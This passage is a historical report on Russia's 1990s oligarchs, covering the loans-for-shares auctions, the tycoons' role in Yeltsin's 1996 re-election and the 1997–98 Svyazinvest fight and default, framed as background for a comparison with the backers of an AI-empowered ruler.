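# Russia's oligarchs from Yeltsin's 1996 campaign to subordination under Putin, and what their fate suggests about the backers of an AI-empowered ruler

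## Who were the Russian oligarchs, and how did they get rich?

In 1996 a handful of Russian business owners helped President Boris Yeltsin win a second term, and in 1999 and 2000 several of them helped Vladimir Putin succeed him. By the end of 2003 the most political of them were in exile or in prison, and the rest kept their companies on Putin's terms. This report covers how they lost their influence, and whether wealthy people who helped a head of state or company executive seize power with advanced artificial intelligence would lose theirs in the same way.

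Russians came to call these men oligarchs, a word that used to mean the members of a small ruling group. In Russia since the 1990s, it has meant very rich business owners who also try to shape national politics.

### The end of the Soviet economy

In the Soviet Union the state owned the factories and oil fields and set the prices. Between 1987 and 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev's government legalised private business and private banks but left many prices fixed. Traders who could buy goods at the state price and sell them at close to the market price kept the difference. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) traces the younger tycoons' first money to this gap. Many older, Soviet-era managers made money more directly, by ceasing to report to the planners and running their plants for their own profit. Russians later called these managers red directors.

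The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Yeltsin, elected Russian president that June, took over a state that was short of money and could barely enforce its own laws. Courts took bribes, statutes contradicted one another, and companies paid gangs or officials for protection. Private banks multiplied, and government bodies kept public money in favoured ones, which could use it while high inflation reduced the real value of what they owed. Some businessmen also drew cash from state companies they did not own. From 1996, for example, a finance company linked to the car dealer Boris Berezovsky managed the money of the state airline, Aeroflot, and he and an associate took income from the arrangement. The Aeroflot example comes from the judgment in *Berezovsky v Abramovich* (Gloster 2012), a London lawsuit that documented much of this history.

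From 1992 the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. People with cash bought vouchers in bulk. Kakha Bendukidze, who had no position in industry or government, collected enough to take control of Uralmash, a large engineering works. Insiders gained even more. The gas monopoly Gazprom exchanged 58.9 percent of its shares for vouchers, and Gazprom itself initially acquired a tenth of the company, which it later sold very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its executives.

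### The bankers and their companies

In late 1996 Berezovsky told the *Financial Times* that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. The names he gave became known as the seven bankers, and they are the first seven here:

- Boris Berezovsky, a mathematician by training, ran the car dealership LogoVAZ and controlled ORT, the television channel with the widest reach in the country.
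- Vladimir Gusinsky owned Most Bank and the television network NTV.
- Mikhail Khodorkovsky controlled Bank Menatep and, from the mid-1990s, the oil company Yukos.
- Vladimir Potanin controlled Oneximbank and, from the same years, the metals producer Norilsk Nickel.
- Mikhail Fridman headed the Alfa group, with its Alfa-Bank and later a large oil business.
- Pyotr Aven, Fridman's partner at Alfa-Bank, had been Yeltsin's minister for foreign trade in 1992.
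- Alexander Smolensky ran Stolichny Bank.
- Roman Abramovich, an oil trader whom few people had heard of in 1996, became the main owner of the oil company Sibneft.

The claim about half the economy was false, though both friends and enemies of the oligarchs kept repeating it. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, added up the 1996 revenues of the seven men's main industrial companies and got about 6 percent of Russia's gross domestic product. Generous allowances for their banks, their television channels and the profits that oil companies hid in trading firms raised the figure to perhaps 15 percent.

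### Wealth and leverage

A very rich man can still have little leverage over a president. Leverage is the ability to change a ruler's decisions by threatening to harm him or to withdraw something he needs.

Berezovsky, by contrast, directly owned only 6.78 percent of LogoVAZ and at most 13.7 percent of its bank in 1996. His strength was in television. In 1994 he persuaded Yeltsin to sell part of the main state channel to private investors, who would pay the running costs and decide what went on air. The state kept 51 percent of the new company, ORT. Berezovsky and his partner Badri Patarkatsishvili at first held only 8 percent, through LogoVAZ, but the other private investors gave Berezovsky authority to vote their shares. Shareholders' meetings required two thirds of the shares to be present, so the state could not run the company without him. Gloster concluded that control of ORT's output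 was the main source of his political influence between 1995 and 2000. Yeltsin was unpopular and faced an election, so he needed the channel, and Berezovsky could turn it against him.

Abramovich had commercial skill but no way into the Kremlin, so he paid Berezovsky for protection. The Russian word for such protection is *krysha*, or roof. In return for payment, a patron uses his connections to get favours for a client and to keep officials and rivals away. Abramovich accepted in court that Berezovsky's connections had been indispensable to the creation of the oil company Sibneft. According to Gloster's *Executive Summary of the Full Judgment of Gloster J* (2012), he said that he made a final payment of $1.3 billion for this help in 2001. Berezovsky sued him, claiming that the money was for his share of the company, which he had been forced to sell for far too little. Berezovsky lost because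 he could not prove a binding agreement that gave him a share, according to Maitland Chambers' *Boris Berezovsky v Roman Abramovich (2012)*.

It is debatable how much leverage the oligarchs had even at their height. Treisman thinks that they lost almost all their main fights in the three years after 1996. The best known came in 1997, when the government sold a stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest. Gusinsky expected the sale to go his way, but the ministers held an honest auction, and Potanin won it at a high price. Gusinsky and Berezovsky then used their media to attack the ministers, and publicised $90,000 advances that members of the privatisation team had received for chapters of a book. This embarrassed the officials, but Potanin kept the stake. In Treisman's view, the red directors did far more to shape economic policy. One of them, Oleg Soskovets, used his position as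 first deputy prime minister to obtain tax exemptions for the metals industry, which the economist Anders Åslund put at about 2 percent of gross domestic product.

### Loans for shares

The scheme that made the oligarchs notorious began with a budget shortfall. The government had counted on about $1.9 billion from privatisation in 1995 but by September had raised only about $36 million, in part because the Duma, the lower house of parliament, had banned the sale of stakes in oil companies. Potanin proposed getting round the ban by having banks lend to the state, with shares in state companies as security. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatisation programme, agreed partly because he wanted to get the largest companies away from managers who were running up debts and diverting assets. Yeltsin signed the decree on 31 August 1995. The scheme worked in four steps.

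1. The government held an auction for the right to lend. Whoever offered the largest loan won.
2. The winner held the pledged shares in trust and managed them. The state remained their owner.
3. The state had until September 1996 to repay the loan and take back its shares. The presidential election fell in June and July, and investors widely expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to cancel the deals if he won. The lenders therefore had a strong interest in Yeltsin's re-election.
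4. If the state did not repay, the lender could auction the shares on its behalf and keep 30 percent of any profit. The state did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

The state pledged 45 percent of Yukos for a loan of $159 million. At the stock market prices of October 1995, those shares were worth about $290 million. Khodorkovsky's group bought them from the lender for about 45 percent less than that, and the state received $159.8 million in total, less than $1 million more than the loan. How good a bargain this was depends on the year used to value the stake. At the end of 1999, the market valued Yukos at $235 million, which made a 45 percent stake worth about $106 million, less than the original loan. In 2003, the company was worth $32.8 billion, and a stake of that size was worth nearly $15 billion.

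The rigging of the Sibneft auction is the best documented, because two of the men involved later had to describe it under oath. Yeltsin had created the company by decree in August 1995 out of an oil producer, a refinery and two smaller firms, and the right to lend against 51 percent of it was auctioned on 28 December. According to Berezovsky, he and the other interested oligarchs had agreed not to compete with one another in any of these auctions. The rules required at least two bidders, so Khodorkovsky's Menatep bid slightly above the minimum and slightly below the intended winner. An aluminium company called Sameko planned a real bid, but Patarkatsishvili flew to its home city, Samara, and got it to withdraw in return for compensation and help with its debts. Berezovsky went to the auction with one bid for $100.3 million and another for $217 million in case Patarkatsishvili failed. The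 group did not have $217 million and would have forfeited a $3 million deposit if it had won with the higher bid. Five minutes before the start, Patarkatsishvili and a man from Sameko walked in with a letter of withdrawal, and Berezovsky handed in the lower bid.

Smolensky's bank was the formal lender of $97.3 million of the $100.3 million loan to the state, but it took almost no risk because it already held deposits for its full share. Of these, $17.3 million came from Abramovich's trading business. The other $80 million was in the accounts of Sibneft's own producer and refinery, which had raised it against their future output. Most of the loan therefore came from money raised against the oil of the company that the state was pledging.

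People could see at the time that the auctions were rigged. The Moscow Times editorial *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* described two linked bids just above the minimum, a rival whom the organisers excluded on a technicality, and the same banks repeatedly winning while another small group bid against them and always lost. Another auction, for 40 percent of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, was held in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed for the day. The company's own pension fund won.

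### Did the winners pay too little?

For years most writers on Russia thought the scheme had tainted the country's capitalism from the start. The journalist Chrystia Freeland called it a "Faustian bargain" between reformers and tycoons and blamed it for the corruption and inequality that followed. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that the new owners had drained the companies and left them close to bankruptcy. Treisman reexamined the figures in 2010 and disagreed with both on most points.

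He first showed how small the scheme was. The government had planned to include 43 companies, but most managers got their companies taken off the list, and only 12 attracted bids, for loans of about $800 million in all. The pledged shares had a market value of $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or 8 to 10 percent of the tiny Russian stock market. Gazprom alone gave away shares worth more than this in exchange for vouchers.

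He then compared what the state received with what the shares were worth on the stock exchange, both when the scheme started and in August and September 1996, when the state could still have bought the stakes back. For five of the largest stakes, his figures are these:

| Company | Buyer | Stake | State received | Market value, October 1995 | Discount, 1995 prices | Discount, 1996 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
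| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | $230m | $264m | 13% | 28% |
| Sibneft | Berezovsky and Abramovich | 51% | $107m | $128m | 16% | 53% |
| Yukos | Khodorkovsky | 45% | $160m | $290m | 45% | 46% |
| Surgutneftegaz | its managers | 40% | $88m | $288m | 69% | 89% |
| LUKoil | its managers | 5% | $41m | $383m | 89% | 88% |

Governments nearly always sell state companies for less than the market price, and studies of sales in other countries have found an average discount of about 34 percent. By that standard, the oligarchs' terms look fairly ordinary, while the red directors' terms look unusually generous. At 1995 prices, Potanin, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky together saved about $185 million, while the managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz saved $542 million. However, the winning bidder for Surgutneftegaz also had to pay off $227 million of the company's tax arrears within ten days. Treisman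 leaves this payment out of the discount, and counting it in full would eliminate the Surgutneftegaz discount at 1995 prices. His conclusion would still hold, because LUKoil's managers alone saved about $342 million.

Treisman's comparison favours the oligarchs in two other ways. First, the stock exchange price was for small parcels of shares, while Sibneft's buyers were getting a majority of the company, for which investors normally pay extra. Second, somebody might have paid more. At several auctions, a bidder whom the organisers had disqualified tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's. Treisman mentions these scenes but adds that some of those bidders may not have had the cash.

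Still, the buyers took real risks. Berezovsky looked for foreign partners to bid for Sibneft and found none. One of his associates said that the investor George Soros put the odds at a hundred to one that the Communists would win and cancel everything. Khodorkovsky said that Yukos came with $3 billion of debt, and its main oil-producing unit was selling its output through a network of gangsters. In 1997 the government had to postpone or cancel auctions of stakes in five other oil companies for lack of bids.

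The evidence supports Treisman's account of what the owners did next better than Stiglitz's. Between 1996 and 2001 pretax profits rose 36-fold at Yukos, 10-fold at Sibneft and 5-fold at Norilsk Nickel, while the price of oil rose only from $21 to $24 a barrel. From 1999 to 2003 oil output grew by 62 percent at the companies that went to oligarchs, by 46 percent at the two that went to red directors, and by 15 percent at three that stayed with the state. Guriev and Rachinsky studied about a thousand industrial firms and found a similar but smaller advantage. In 2002 productivity grew about 8 percent faster in oligarch-owned firms than in those of other private Russian owners. They found no clear difference for earlier years, and they allow that political connections may explain part of the gap.

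Treisman concedes to the critics that the auctions looked corrupt and that letting interested parties run them was a scandal. For three years afterwards, he writes, the winners forced out minority shareholders by both fair and unfair means. He also admits that he cannot explain why the government didn't take the shares back in August 1996. With Yeltsin safely re-elected, it could have found $800 million, reclaimed the shares and sold them for more. He guesses that the officials who mattered were too busy keeping a gravely ill president alive to start a fight with the bankers, and nobody has produced evidence of a bribe.

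Freeland's charge about inequality is harder to settle. Only three of the seven bankers won anything in the loans-for-shares scheme, and only eight of the 87 Russians on the 2008 *Forbes* billionaires list had taken part in it, so most of Russia's very rich clearly made their fortunes some other way. But by Guriev and Rachinsky's estimates, the three largest fortunes in spring 2004 belonged to Khodorkovsky, to Abramovich, and to Potanin and his partner, all of whom had won their main companies through the scheme.

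### Who the new business elite were

Eight men are too few to generalise from, but *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Braguinsky, 2009) covers 296. Of these, 176 appeared in Russian rankings of top business figures between 1995 and 1999, and the other 120 were partners and hidden owners whose role came out later. Braguinsky counts them all as oligarchs, which is a looser use of the word than this report's, since many of them kept out of politics.

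Braguinsky split the oligarchs by what they had done before the Soviet Union collapsed. The 132 insiders had run the same company in Soviet times, had held high office in the party or government, or were relatives or old colleagues of people who had. The other 164 were outsiders. In 1995 the average insider was 48 and the average outsider 38. Outsiders were more likely to have attended an elite college (46 percent against 30) and much less likely to work in the field they had studied. Almost half of them made their first fortune in finance, usually in a bank or investment company they had founded. About 23 percent of outsiders were Jewish, compared with 2 percent of insiders and less than 1 percent of the population. Braguinsky reads this as a sign of how firmly the Soviet system had kept Jews out of senior posts.

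Both kinds of tycoon soon came to depend on friends in government to keep their companies safe. Braguinsky classed tycoons on his list as Yeltsin's supporters if Yeltsin had formally thanked them, or their close partners or relatives, for help with the 1996 campaign. Panels of Russian experts rated the supporters about 23 percent more influential than other tycoons in 1996. By 1998 and 1999 that advantage had shrunk by half or more. Because the ratings start only in 1996, they don't show whether backing Yeltsin made men influential or whether men who were already influential chose to back him.

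Braguinsky also found that 130 of the 296 lost control of their companies against their will between 1995 and 2006, whether to the state, a hostile buyer or their own partners. The average rate, about 5 percent a year, was almost the same under Putin as under Yeltsin. Insiders made up 63 percent of the victims under Yeltsin and 41 percent under Putin. About one in five of those who lost their companies under Yeltsin also suffered arrest, prosecution, forced emigration or a physical attack, compared with more than half under Putin. Tycoons who had backed Yeltsin in 1996 were not measurably less likely to lose their companies, even while he was president. Under Putin they were more likely to lose them, though the statistical evidence for that is weak.

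## What did the oligarchs do for Yeltsin in 1996, and did it decide the election?

Yeltsin entered 1996 very unpopular and in poor health after several heart attacks. The Strengthening Democratic Institutions Project (1996), a Harvard University group that followed the election, put his approval rating in January at 6 percent, though Yeltsin later remembered it as 3 percent. In the parliamentary election of December 1995, the Communists had won 22.3 percent of the party vote, while the party Yeltsin sponsored won a little over 10 percent. The economy was still shrinking, and his army was stuck in a war against separatists in Chechnya. In January he dismissed Chubais, whom the Communists wanted to jail for selling off state property.

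### From Davos to the runoff

In early February several tycoons attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. Berezovsky watched Western politicians and executives there treat Zyuganov as Russia's next president. According to the historian Amy Knight in *The Kremlin's Noose*, he then telephoned Gusinsky. The two had been bitter rivals, and their banks had fought over Aeroflot's business. They agreed to stop feuding and rescue Yeltsin's campaign. Khodorkovsky and Vladimir Vinogradov, the head of Inkombank, joined them. The group asked Chubais, who was also in Davos and out of work, to put together a campaign team.

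Yeltsin already had a campaign team, led by Soskovets (the first deputy prime minister), Alexander Korzhakov (Yeltsin's chief bodyguard and drinking companion) and Mikhail Barsukov (the head of the domestic security service). A few weeks after Davos, Chubais and six bankers went to the Kremlin, where Chubais told Yeltsin that he was sure to lose unless he let them help. Yeltsin first answered that they had the wrong information, but ended by thanking Chubais. The tycoons paid Chubais at least $50,000 a month.

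The two teams soon clashed over whether to hold the election. On 17 March, with Korzhakov and Soskovets urging him on, Yeltsin had his aides draft a plan to dissolve the Duma, ban the Communist Party and postpone the presidential vote until 1998. His interior minister objected strongly, but Yeltsin didn't give way until his daughter Tatyana Dyachenko and Chubais intervened. Chubais argued with him for an hour. Yeltsin later wrote that he had almost decided to go ahead and was grateful to both for stopping him.

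The tycoons themselves did not always insist on holding the vote. In April the head of the privatisation agency and the prime minister talked openly about repaying the loans-for-shares lenders and taking back the shares. The tycoons then met Zyuganov to discuss cooperation, in what Treisman calls an odd flirtation. Late that month thirteen of them, including Berezovsky, sent the leading candidates a letter asking them to agree on a joint policy and threatening to withhold money from any who ignored the letter. Berezovsky also urged Yeltsin and Zyuganov to cancel or delay the election and form a coalition. According to the Harvard group's bulletin, *Russian Election Watch* (1996), he said that the problem was "finding a legal way to do it".

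This was the tycoons' most open threat to withdraw their support during the campaign. Treisman doesn't know whether they meant to scare the Kremlin, and some people at the time suspected that Yeltsin had put them up to it. In early May Korzhakov also publicly called for postponing the election. Yeltsin told him to stay out of politics, and the thirteen businessmen sent a second letter denouncing extremists around both main candidates. On 9 May, three members of the Harvard group still put the chance that the election would take place in June at 65 to 70 percent.

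In the first round, on 16 June, Yeltsin won 35 percent and Zyuganov 32. Alexander Lebed, a retired general who campaigned on law and order, came third with almost 15 percent, and the liberal Grigory Yavlinsky won 7. Berezovsky had met Lebed in early May and offered him secret funding and a government post in return for his endorsement in the second round. Two days after the vote Lebed endorsed Yeltsin, who made him secretary of the Security Council, the body that coordinates defence and security policy.

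On 19 June Korzhakov's guards arrested two of Chubais's campaign aides as they left the main government building with a box of cash. Knight puts the sum at $50,000 and NeMoskva's *30 Years of the "Vote or Lose" Campaign* (2026) at $538,000. Berezovsky, Gusinsky and Chubais heard the news at Berezovsky's club. They had ORT and NTV report late that evening that the security services were attempting a coup. Berezovsky telephoned Dyachenko, Yeltsin's daughter, who came at one in the morning and stayed all night. Korzhakov's men were watching the club, and the group reckoned they wouldn't storm it while she was inside. In the morning Chubais went to see Yeltsin, who dismissed Korzhakov, Barsukov and Soskovets on national television.

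Yeltsin had another heart attack on 26 June. His staff told the public that he had a cold, and the networks did not pursue the story. On 3 July he beat Zyuganov by 53.8 percent to 40.3, a margin of about ten million votes.

### Whose money was it?

The law allowed each candidate to spend $2.9 million, but private estimates put spending by Yeltsin's side in the hundreds of millions. His television advertisements cost between $15,000 and $30,000 a minute, so the whole legal budget would have bought only about 100 to 190 minutes. OSCE/ODIHR's *Election for the President of the Russian Federation* (1996) points out a large gap in the law, which let a separate organisation spend as much as it liked on a candidate's behalf.

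The tycoons' share of the total is unknown. Berezovsky told the *Financial Times* that his group had given about $3 million (Freeland, Thornhill and Gower, 1996, *Moscow's Group of Seven*). That is almost exactly the legal limit, and it can't be the full cost of the campaign others described.

It is also unclear whether the money was the oligarchs' own. David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* concluded that some of them made a net profit from the campaign. According to Knight, the government let their banks buy its bonds at a deep discount, and the banks resold the bonds at the market price and gave all or part of the gain to the campaign. If a bank paid $80 for a bond worth $100, sold it and gave the campaign $15, the bank made $5 and the treasury received $20 less than it would have from a normal sale. According to other accounts, the tycoons paid into a secret campaign fund in return for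 the loans-for-shares auctions they had won and for future privatisation deals.

If Hoffman is right, the state paid for much of Yeltsin's campaign and the bankers took a commission. The bankers would still have been useful, because they could quietly move money that the government couldn't openly spend on a candidate's advertising. But Yeltsin would have depended on them much less than a candidate funded from his donors' own fortunes. Hoffman's account also makes it harder to argue that Yeltsin had to buy their help with loans for shares. Treisman doubts that anyway, since the tycoons had good reason to fear a Communist president. Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions and still gave Yeltsin the use of NTV.

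### Television and campaign staff

The three national channels that mattered in 1996 all backed Yeltsin: Berezovsky's ORT, Gusinsky's NTV and RTR, which the state owned outright. The European Institute for the Media found that Yeltsin received 53 percent of the coverage and Zyuganov 18 percent. It also scored each candidate's coverage, adding a point for every favourable story and subtracting one for every hostile story. Yeltsin scored +492 and Zyuganov -313 before the first round, and +247 and -240 before the second. In the 1991 presidential election, only one of the two national channels had supported Yeltsin, and the other had freely criticised him.

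NTV's switch to supporting Yeltsin was the most striking, because its reporting from Chechnya had angered the Kremlin so much that Korzhakov sent armed men to harass Gusinsky's guards in December 1994. During the 1996 campaign, NTV's president, Igor Malashenko, ran media relations for Yeltsin while keeping his job at the channel. According to *Assessing Russia's Democratic Presidential Election* (1996), a longer account from the Harvard group, he met the campaign's strategists every morning and evening and discussed what the lead story should be.

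The tycoons were only one reason for the friendly coverage. Yeltsin had replaced RTR's independent-minded director in February. Officials told editors and publishers that their newspaper licences and office leases were under review. The campaign also paid for stories, in one case $1,000 for a television item. Many journalists needed no pressure because they expected a Communist government to close their outlets. Without Berezovsky and Gusinsky, Yeltsin would probably still have had RTR and much of the press. The two men added ORT, which had the widest reach, and NTV, which viewers had seen criticise him.

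The campaign staff may have helped Yeltsin as much as the television channels did. Chubais hired pollsters, political analysts and media specialists to decide which voters to pursue and what to tell them, and he controlled the campaign's spending. The campaign sent rock bands around the country under the slogan "Vote or Lose". A free newspaper called *God Forbid*, whose backers were hard to trace, printed ten million copies of its first issue to warn against the Communists. The Harvard group named five people as the main organisers of the victory. The tycoons had supplied two of them, Chubais and Malashenko, and the others were Dyachenko, Yeltsin's senior aide Viktor Ilyushin, and Yuri Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow.

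### Would Yeltsin have lost without them?

Knight thinks Yeltsin probably would have lost without the oligarchs' help. *Yeltsin's foundation, Putin's Russia* (Riefer, 2016) also says the pact with the oligarchs secured the victory. Participants say much the same. Chubais, who later fell out with Berezovsky and had no reason to flatter him, said Berezovsky had played one of the most important roles in the election, perhaps the key one.

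Yeltsin's rise from 6 percent in January to 54 percent in July is weaker evidence that the oligarchs decided the election than it looks, because the first number is an approval rating and the second is his share of the vote in a runoff against Zyuganov, the Communist candidate. Someone who thought Yeltsin a bad president could still prefer him to a Communist, and the Harvard group believed that millions did. Zyuganov's support was also limited. He won 32 percent in the first round and gained only 8 points in the second, while Yeltsin gained more than 18. To reverse the result, about five million people, or one in eight of Yeltsin's July voters, would have had to choose Zyuganov instead.

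Several other things helped Yeltsin.

**State spending.** Yeltsin doubled the minimum pension, promised to compensate people who had lost their savings to inflation, and handed out money and favours on more than thirty trips around the country. The government made the central bank provide about $1 billion to help pay for this. Treisman argued in *Foreign Affairs* soon afterwards that the spending won the election. He cited a finding that Yeltsin's effort to pay overdue wages had swayed 38 percent of voters towards him, more than any other issue listed. Phillips (1999) objects in *Leaving the Past Behind* that Zyuganov promised the same things and that much of Yeltsin's money never arrived. The 1996 budget, for instance, covered only a fifth of the benefits due to veterans.

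Household survey data support part of each argument. About half of Russian workers were still owed wages when they voted. Richter (2006), in *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia*, estimates that the arrears reduced Yeltsin's support among workers from about 65 percent to 49, and his second-round vote by about 4 percent. So Russians voted partly on whether they had been paid, as Treisman's argument requires, but so many were still owed wages that the spending can hardly explain the whole victory.

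**The IMF loan.** In 1996 the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Russia about $10 billion in monthly instalments, on condition that the government kept the money supply under control. The loan eased the strain on the budget and made Yeltsin look trusted by the West. The central bank ran its net reserves down from $16 billion to $12.5 billion to defend the rouble. The Moscow Times' *The Elections Financial Fallout* judged that Russia had probably missed the fund's targets. The fund withheld an instalment on 23 July, almost three weeks after the runoff.

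Lebed's endorsement gave Yeltsin a popular critic of crime and corruption for the second round, when Yeltsin was too ill to campaign. The Harvard group called winning Lebed over the most significant strategic move of the campaign. But it can't really be separated from the oligarchs' help as an explanation for Yeltsin's victory, because according to Chubais, offering Lebed a post was entirely Berezovsky's idea. The European observers noticed that Lebed's support rose late in the first round, after Yeltsin's managers had decided to give Lebed more television time. They took this as circumstantial evidence that friendly coverage won votes.

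Television spread fear of the Communists, and Zyuganov's party made this easy. Unlike the former ruling parties that had won elections in Poland, Hungary and Lithuania, it had kept its name and still defended the Soviet past. On 15 March its deputies led the Duma in declaring the break-up of the Soviet Union illegal. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, a general who had joined the failed coup of 1991 later remarked that the party's published programme was only the "minimum" one, which suggested that it was hiding a more radical plan.

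**Fraud.** Officials in Chechnya reported a million votes, exactly 70 percent of them for Yeltsin, though international observers thought fewer than 500,000 adults lived there. In Tatarstan, regional officials moved first-round votes from other candidates to Yeltsin, and local officials threatened to cut off the gas to villages that voted against him. The European observers still concluded that the result reflected what voters wanted, while the Harvard group thought the count was probably fair but said the evidence wasn't conclusive. Even if every Yeltsin vote in Chechnya was false, those votes made up only about 700,000 of his ten-million-vote margin.

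These causes overlap too much for anyone to say how much each contributed to the result. The best way to measure television's effect would be to compare similar places that did and did not receive a channel, as economists later did with NTV for the 1999 parliamentary election. That comparison would be less useful for 1996, because all three networks supported Yeltsin and a town without NTV could still watch the other two. Polls taken before and after the coverage changed can't isolate the effect of the coverage either, because the press swung behind Yeltsin at about the time that he recovered his energy, began spending and replaced his campaign managers.

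The tycoons' help probably mattered most in the spring, before the contest narrowed to two candidates. Early in the year, at least four candidates besides Zyuganov, including Lebed and Yavlinsky, polled as well as Yeltsin or better. Any of them might have faced Zyuganov in the second round and beaten him. Yeltsin therefore had to become the only plausible alternative to the Communists, and television was well suited to making him so. The European Institute for the Media found that the networks marginalized every rival except Zyuganov until they began to promote Lebed. Once Yeltsin faced only Zyuganov, he had a large advantage, mainly because of who his opponent was.

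The tycoons also affected whether Yeltsin had to face the voters. Carnegie Endowment (2016) treats a cancelled election or a ban on the Communists as a real possibility that spring, with a risk of street violence like that of October 1993, when Yeltsin used the army against parliament. Chubais helped prevent this while he was on the tycoons' payroll. If Korzhakov had got his way, Yeltsin might well have stayed in office without an election. So even if the tycoons' help decided the election, it may not have been his only way to keep power.

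### Posts, access and a boast

Yeltsin rewarded the businessmen quickly. On 16 July he appointed Chubais as his chief of staff, as they had proposed. In August Potanin became first deputy prime minister in charge of the economy. Aven told Freeland and her colleagues that the big banks had decided together to put one of their own into the government. At the end of October Berezovsky became deputy secretary of the Security Council. By then Yeltsin had dismissed Lebed, whom he no longer needed after the election.

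NTV, which had been allowed to broadcast only in the evenings, received a licence for longer hours. Yeltsin signed a decree giving Potanin's Norilsk Nickel tax exemptions and other aid worth around $1 billion just before he appointed Potanin to the government, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, Inc*.

Access may have been worth more than the posts. Yeltsin was waiting for heart surgery and could do little work for months. Decisions passed to his daughter, Tatyana Dyachenko, his close advisers and a few businessmen, a circle that Russians called the Family. The seven bankers met every week and worked closely with Chubais, and Berezovsky called Dyachenko "the most effective channel" for informing the president. In November Gusinsky told American diplomats that an oligarchy ran Russia, that he belonged to it, and that it would last for some time, according to declassified embassy records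 cited in *The rise and fall of the Russian oligarchy* (Stack, 2015).

Treisman doubts that government jobs gave the oligarchs much power over policy. Potanin lasted about six months in government and Berezovsky about a year. The jobs let them lobby from the inside and interfere in appointments, but Treisman knows of no decision they influenced in that time that the president or prime minister wasn't already inclined to make. The Norilsk decree doesn't contradict him, since it came before Potanin took office, though it is hard to believe it had nothing to do with the election.

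Berezovsky's boast about controlling half of the economy dates from the same autumn. Even Treisman's 6 percent is probably too high for the bankers' industrial companies. It counts all the revenue of nine firms, including Aeroflot and the carmaker AvtoVAZ, as though the bankers fully controlled them, but in some they were only managing shares that the state had pledged. It also compares revenue with GDP, which overstates the firms' size because GDP excludes the materials and services that companies buy from one another.

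Analysts doubted the boast at the time. Gusinsky's Most Bank ranked only 18th in Russia by assets and Alfa-Bank 19th. Gazprom and LUKoil, two of the largest companies in the country, were outside the group, and Gazprom had its own connection to the government through the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, who had once run the company. The group's membership was also loose. Vinogradov had attended both Davos and the Kremlin meeting, but Berezovsky left him off the list, and that autumn Vinogradov's bank was feuding with the others over privatisation.

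Viktor Levashov, a Moscow political analyst, thought that Berezovsky was "trying to place a higher price tag on himself". Treisman similarly argues that the oligarchs' reputation for running the country attracted investors and made lower-level officials respectful and helpful, whether or not the president was listening to them.

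## How did the oligarchs help Putin to power, and why did they trust him?

The tycoons had worked together to re-elect Yeltsin, but within a year they were fighting one another in public. By the time he had to choose a successor, few of them had much bargaining power left, and they no longer agreed on whom to support.

### The fight over Svyazinvest

In July 1997 the government offered for sale a quarter of Svyazinvest, a holding company with stakes in more than 85 regional telephone operators. Gusinsky had spent a year preparing to buy it, with the approval of the privatisation minister, Alfred Kokh. But that spring Yeltsin had put Chubais and Boris Nemtsov, a provincial governor, in charge of economic reform, and they wanted to stop choosing the winners of such sales in advance. On 23 July Gusinsky, Potanin and Berezovsky flew to the south of France, where Chubais was on holiday, to propose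 that Gusinsky get the Svyazinvest stake and Potanin the next large company to be sold. Chubais refused, and according to *The Kremlin's Noose*, Berezovsky told him that he was starting a war. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Gusinsky later confirmed the meeting but said they had discussed only the "general rules of the game".

Potanin's group won two days later with a bid of $1,875 million, of which George Soros supplied $900 million. The minimum bid was $1,180 million. Gusinsky's group, which included Fridman's Alfa-Bank and the Spanish company Telefónica, bid $1,710 million. According to Euromoney's *The battle for Svyazinvest* (1997), a banker on the losing side said that Telefónica had withdrawn about $200 million at the last minute, which would have been enough for Gusinsky's group to win.

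Gusinsky's newspaper *Segodnya* ran the headline "The Money Stank", and Berezovsky's ORT also attacked the sale, although RFE/RL noted that most people considered the sale fair. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Nemtsov accused the channels' owners of spite and said Gusinsky's firm had hoped to get the shares "for a song". Berezovsky told his associate Alex Goldfarb that he didn't care whether Gusinsky got the company, but objected to Chubais deciding such things as though Chubais were the state.

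Both sides lost. Kokh resigned in August. On 5 November Yeltsin dismissed Berezovsky from the Security Council at the request of Chubais and Nemtsov. A week later a journalist close to Gusinsky revealed the privatisation team's book advances, and Yeltsin took the finance ministry away from Chubais. Sergei Lisovsky, who had worked on the 1996 campaign, had warned the two tycoons against destroying Chubais. He told them that Chubais would never jail them, because he had made them capitalists, and that anyone who replaced him would treat them cruelly.

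### The default of August 1998

On 17 August 1998, with oil prices low and its debts growing, the government stopped supporting the rouble, defaulted on its domestic debt and suspended payments on foreign debt for ninety days. By the end of September the rouble had lost 61 percent of its value. This was disastrous for banks that held government bonds and owed dollars abroad. Khodorkovsky's Menatep, Smolensky's bank and Vinogradov's Inkombank failed, but Fridman's Alfa-Bank survived.

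Tycoons who also owned exporters were better protected. Berezovsky had no large bank to lose, and Sibneft sold its oil for dollars while paying its workers in roubles, so the devaluation cut its costs. But the default ended a source of political influence that the bankers had held since 1995. The government had relied on them to lend it money and trade its bonds, and the survivors could no longer do much of either. The most valuable thing a tycoon could offer the Kremlin for the next election was a television channel, and only Berezovsky and Gusinsky had one.

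Berezovsky could still influence appointments, but only briefly. The Irish Times' *Russia bows to the rule of the seven bankers* credits him with getting Yeltsin to dismiss the prime minister, Sergei Kiriyenko, and nominate Chernomyrdin again. He worked through Dyachenko and Valentin Yumashev, Yeltsin's chief of staff. But the Duma rejected Chernomyrdin, and Yeltsin had to settle on Yevgeny Primakov, the foreign minister and former head of foreign intelligence. Primakov had parliament's support and chose his own ministers, so he did not need the Family. Goldfarb remembered that Berezovsky's club was empty that autumn.

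### Primakov and Luzhkov

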